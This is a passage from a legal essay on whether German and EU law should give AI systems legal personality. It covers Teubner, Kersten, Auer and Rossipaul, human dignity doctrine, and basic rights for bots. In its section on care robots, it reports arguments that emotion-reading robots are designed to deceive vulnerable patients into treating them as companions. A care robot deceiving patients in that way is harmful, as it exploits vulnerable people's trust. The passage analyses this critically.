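Teubner makes the most developed case for a limited status. In his view, a software agent acts autonomously in the legal sense if it has to choose between alternatives and does so by optimising several criteria, and if its programmer can neither explain the choice afterwards nor predict the next one. Intelligence and consciousness don't matter. He then appeals to equal treatment. If a firm uses an employee to perform a contract and the employee makes a culpable mistake, the firm is liable under section 278 of the Civil Code. If the firm gives the same task to an autonomous program, the firm can escape liability by showing that it did nothing wrong itself. To close this gap, Teubner would treat the program as the firm's assistant, which requires giving the program limited legal subjectivity.

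Many lawyers would prefer strict liability, which makes the operator pay regardless of fault, as the keeper of a car does. Teubner objects that these rules deal with dangerous things, whereas an agent's characteristic risk is a bad decision, and that they usually exclude purely financial loss. The second objection is strong, but a legislature could meet it with a broader liability rule. His test of autonomy also covers many systems today, since developers can rarely explain or predict individual outputs of large neural networks.

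The law professor Christiane Wendehorst rejects the electronic person outright. She does not accept that algorithms which optimise and rewrite themselves are a reason to treat machines like people, even in a few respects. Forster and Rieder credit her with an alternative, the "E-GmbH", a new type of company that would be liable for what its robot does, with a fund backing that liability. This would avoid the argument over whether a robot can be a person. Forster and Rieder dismiss it as a detour that adds problems of company law. That seems too quick, because lawyers already know how to register, supervise and wind up a company, and would have to invent equivalent procedures for a robot.

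Their survey sorts the options by how much legal status each would give robots. Granting only the ability to make contracts would break with the system of the Civil Code, which presupposes legal capacity. Full legal capacity would go too far and raise questions such as whether a robot may marry. They propose electronic persons as a third category, beside natural and juristic persons, with only the rights and duties that dealings with robots require. Yet they close by warning that the line between human and machine should remain fundamental, which is in tension with their proposal.

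Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, starts from the position that AI systems are undoubtedly legal objects today. Recognising one as a legal subject would give a purely mechanical thing that status for the first time. She looks for a position between those who see the electronic person as a solution and those who fear for the primacy of human beings. Her book also covers practical questions that the debate over principle tends to skip: when the status would begin and end, whether a register is necessary, who would represent the system and what assets would back it. Copying makes it especially hard to define when the status begins and ends. If a firm runs 500 copies of one agent on Monday and deletes 499 on Tuesday, a statute would have to determine how many persons there were and what happened to their debts.

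### The law in December 2026

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020, Parliament declared that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

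EU legislation has since placed its duties on people and companies. The AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them. Its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers and certain other businesses liable for defective software. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, so it wouldn't help Anna with her oat milk. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability that might have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

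## Human dignity and the line between people and machines

Any legal status for machines would have to be compatible with Article 1(1) of the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Most other basic rights have limits. For example, the state may take a farmer's field for a railway line if it pays compensation, because courts weigh property against the public interest. Courts don't weigh dignity against anything, so a measure that violates it is unlawful however much good it would do. Article 79(3) prevents even a constitutional amendment from changing this.

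This rule is a response to the Nazi state, but there is also a principled reason for it. In the 1950s, the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig drew on Kant to develop the "object formula", which holds that the state violates dignity when it degrades a human being to a mere object or means. Anyone who proposes to trade one person's dignity for the benefit of many others is already treating that person as a means.

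The Federal Constitutional Court applied this reasoning in 2006 to a statute that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner before terrorists could crash it into a target such as a full stadium. Shooting it down might have saved thousands of people on the ground, and the passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway. The Court still struck down the power, partly because the state would have been using the passengers' deaths to save others. It had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft that was unmanned or carried only the attackers.

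When an absolute rule bars lawyers from weighing dignity against security, they can still dispute what counts as a violation and argue that a case doesn't affect dignity at all. In 1970 the Court upheld secret telephone surveillance that its targets might never learn about. The majority reasoned that the law often treats people as objects, and that this violates dignity only if it expresses contempt for a person's worth. Three judges dissented.

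### The clone

Kersten addressed how far human dignity extends long before he wrote about machines. In *Das Klonen von Menschen*, Kersten (2004) argued that cloning human beings violates their dignity, their physical and psychological integrity, and their right to equality. He held that the violation begins with the cloning of a single totipotent cell.

Some cases are easy under the object formula, such as cloning a child solely to obtain tissue for somebody else. Kersten separately considers a couple who only want a child, where it is harder to say what is wrong. He doesn't rely on the popular idea that genes determine who a person becomes. According to the constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier, who reviewed the book for the Süddeutsche Zeitung (2005), Kersten objects that other people deliberately assign the clone a genome, while everyone else gets theirs by chance, and that this denies the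 clone's standing as a subject and takes away a "natural fate".

Dreier agreed with the ban on reproductive cloning but not with this argument for it. He found it paradoxical that the state would protect the clone's dignity by ensuring that the clone never exists. He preferred to base the ban on the conditions under which free and equal people can live together. He was also unconvinced that arguments about freedom and equality apply to a cluster of about 200 cells that nobody intends to implant in a womb.

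The thesis is useful for thinking about machines because it makes dignity depend on being human, which a machine is not, however well it reasons. An artificial origin does not exclude a being, since a clone would come from a laboratory and still have full dignity. A lack of intelligence does not exclude a being either, since it can have dignity as a single cell.

### People with machine parts

*Autonomie im Recht* (Bumke and Röthel 2017) collects the papers from a lecture series at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, including Kersten's *Die Konsistenz des Menschlichen*. The subtitle of Kersten's essay refers to "post- and transhuman dimensions" of autonomy. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, while posthumanists question the special position of humans. Kersten writes, as quoted by Rossipaul, that dignity guarantees "the consistency of the human" in hybrid combinations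 of human actors and nonhuman "actants", Bruno Latour's word for things that influence what happens.

On the most likely reading, a person closely connected to machines remains a human being in the full legal sense. The Constitutional Court's case law leads to the same result. In a 1992 decision on the horror film *The Evil Dead*, the court held that everyone has dignity regardless of their characteristics, achievements or social status, even if their physical or mental condition prevents them from acting meaningfully. A woman with an artificial heart, two bionic legs and a brain implant therefore has the same dignity as her neighbour, even if the implant makes her more intelligent.

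### The floor that watches

In the 2018 essay *Unterwachen und Schlafen*, Kersten reviews a book by media scholars. One of them, Stefan Rieger, discusses a sensor floor that tracks a resident's movements and reacts when something goes wrong. Rieger calls this voluntary external control, in which old people give up some independence to keep living independently.

Kersten treats the paradox in legal terms as a conflict within one person's general right of personality. The right protects both the resident's wish to run her own life at home and her wish not to be watched there. Unlike dignity, this right can be weighed against other interests, but weighing usually compares the interests of different people, and here both interests belong to the resident. Constantly telling her what the floor is recording would not help much, because users want the monitoring to go unnoticed.

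Kersten tentatively suggests offering different forms of assisted living, so that residents can choose deliberately and the technology doesn't become paternalistic. For example, an 84-year-old woman who has fallen twice might choose a floor that calls for help only when somebody lies still, a floor that also reports changes in her walk to her doctor, or an alarm button on her wrist.

The suggestion works only if Helga can afford more than one option and understands them. If she develops dementia and then objects to the floor, somebody must decide whether her earlier choice still binds her. Christian Bumke raises the same problem for medical treatment in the introduction to the volume he edited with Röthel, and notes that the law can give priority to the wishes a patient expresses now.

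### Care robots, cars and weapons

Care robots that read emotions make a deliberate choice harder. Anna Tuschling, another contributor to the book, argues that their designers aim to trick people into taking a machine seriously as an emotional partner. Kersten adds that users increasingly trick themselves as the interface becomes less noticeable. For him, this raises the highly contested constitutional question of whether the state may protect people from themselves, which he leaves open.

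Hochmann-Glattmann (2021), in *Autonome technische (Pflege-)Systeme und die Menschenwürde*, examines care robots under the object formula. Her thesis covers deception, schematic treatment, loss of the power to decide and pressure to adapt to the machine. Whether a robot deceives patients depends partly on whether they can recognise it as a robot, and some groups of patients are especially vulnerable. A lonely man who enjoys talking to a robot seal is in a different position from one who believes it is alive.

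Kersten asks where the interface between human and machine may disappear in self-driving cars and where it must reappear. Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn away from the traffic, but they must be ready to take over when the car prompts them, so the car needs a steering wheel and a clear warning. For driverless vehicles, a 2021 statute requires a human technical supervisor who can approve manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off remotely, which moves the interface to a control room. The statute also bars the software from weighing human lives by personal characteristics, so it may not, for example, spare a child rather than a pensioner because of their ages.

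In his chapter on autonomous weapons, Michael Andreas argues that people use robots to do things they no longer trust themselves to do ethically, such as killing in war, and then discuss only how efficient the robots are. Kersten calls this thesis far-sighted. He also takes up Andreas's point that people accept a machine's decisions more easily when it has a human shape or voice, which is a poor reason to trust it. But he doesn't derive a ban on autonomous weapons from human dignity, and he refers readers to another article for the legal questions.

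### An open image of the human being

Designers always make assumptions about the user. Kevin Liggieri's chapter traces these assumptions through the history of a German ergonomics research institute, which set out to fit machines to people. Liggieri objects that people have no fixed nature for machines to fit, since their nature changes with their technology.

Kersten concludes that lawyers should examine these pictures in the light of basic rights, but thinks they are badly prepared to do so. The Constitutional Court has used an "image of the human being" since 1954, when it described the individual as bound to the community and not as an isolated sovereign. Many scholars understandably distrust the idea, because a judge with a fixed image of human nature could use it to tell people how to live. Kersten complains of doctrinal "anti-reflexes" against the idea.

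Kersten therefore wants an open image, as a pragmatic aid for finding the basic-rights problems in a new technology. A lawyer applying it to Helga's floor would ask whether the designers thought of her only as somebody who might fall. She may also want to dance, or to have a visitor stay overnight without her daughter finding out. The image would help show which interests the designers had left out, though it would not decide the case.

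### Legal status without dignity

Legal capacity does not confer dignity. A limited company can own a patent and sue over it, but it has no dignity, and its shareholders may split it or wind it up without degrading anyone. A machine with limited rights would not acquire dignity either. Rossipaul cites four of Kersten's texts, published between 2015 and 2019, for the view that Article 1(1) does not rule out new legal subjects.

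The comparison with companies answers the fear that machines would gain dignity, but not the fear that legal personality for machines would harm people. Rossipaul quotes the private lawyer Horst Eidenmüller, who sees such personality as "the dehumanizing of the world". Whether that happens depends on which rights machines receive and against whom they can use them, and the comparison with companies cannot settle those questions.

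The legal scholar Marietta Auer headed one passage of her 2019 reply to Teubner *Menschenwürde kommt nur Menschen zu* ("Only human beings have human dignity"). Auer points out that the law grants legal subjectivity chiefly to natural persons, and that an ability to communicate or to make unpredictable decisions doesn't explain why. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own life responsibly through law, and a machine doesn't gain that ability once its computing power passes some threshold. Auer also doubts that liability could influence a program, since its developers could just program it not to exceed its authority.

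Kersten could accept much of this. He reserves dignity for people, and in the 2018 essay he endorses a broadly Kantian notion of autonomy as a guide for ethics and law. But he treats legal subjectivity as a practical tool, so he doesn't need to show that a machine is autonomous in Auer's sense. Auer is also less strict than her heading suggests, since she says she would prefer legal capacity for forests, ponds and mudflats. Her objection that the new status is unnecessary therefore damages the case for electronic persons more than her point about dignity does.

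Teubner had written that anyone who thinks delegating decisions to algorithms violates dignity should ban the practice openly. Auer goes too far when she replies that dignity gives no reason for such a ban because only people make autonomous decisions in the legal sense. The object formula concerns how the state treats the person affected, so a public authority that let software sort patients like objects could violate their dignity even though the software decided nothing in Auer's sense.

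### Opinions and art without a human author

Rossipaul's doctoral thesis, which Kersten supervised, considers two basic rights that seem especially human, freedom of opinion and artistic freedom. The Constitutional Court described freedom of opinion in 1958, and artistic creation in 1971, as a most immediate expression of personality. Rossipaul nevertheless extends both rights to AI. These conclusions are Rossipaul's own, although Rossipaul thanks Kersten in the preface for encouraging the openness they required.

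Rossipaul starts from the human-centred constitution, in which dignity remains the highest value. A new legal subject must never call the intrinsic worth of human beings into question, which Rossipaul considers important in view of German history. It must also be useful for people's life together. Rossipaul argues that basic rights are universal but not exclusive to humans, and that Article 19(3) can cover an entity with no people behind it.

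For freedom of opinion, Rossipaul shifts the focus from the individual speaker to communication as a process that no single participant controls. A bot's post can contribute to that process even if the bot has no personality to express. Rossipaul similarly uses an open concept of art that can include a creative AI's work, and does not attribute that work to the AI's user.

The shift explains why the law might protect a bot's posts, but not why the bot itself must hold the right. If a city orders a bot that reports late buses to shut down, its operator can go to court, and its readers can invoke their freedom to inform themselves. Giving the bot its own right would matter mainly if the bot had no identifiable operator, and then somebody would still have to bring the case on its behalf.
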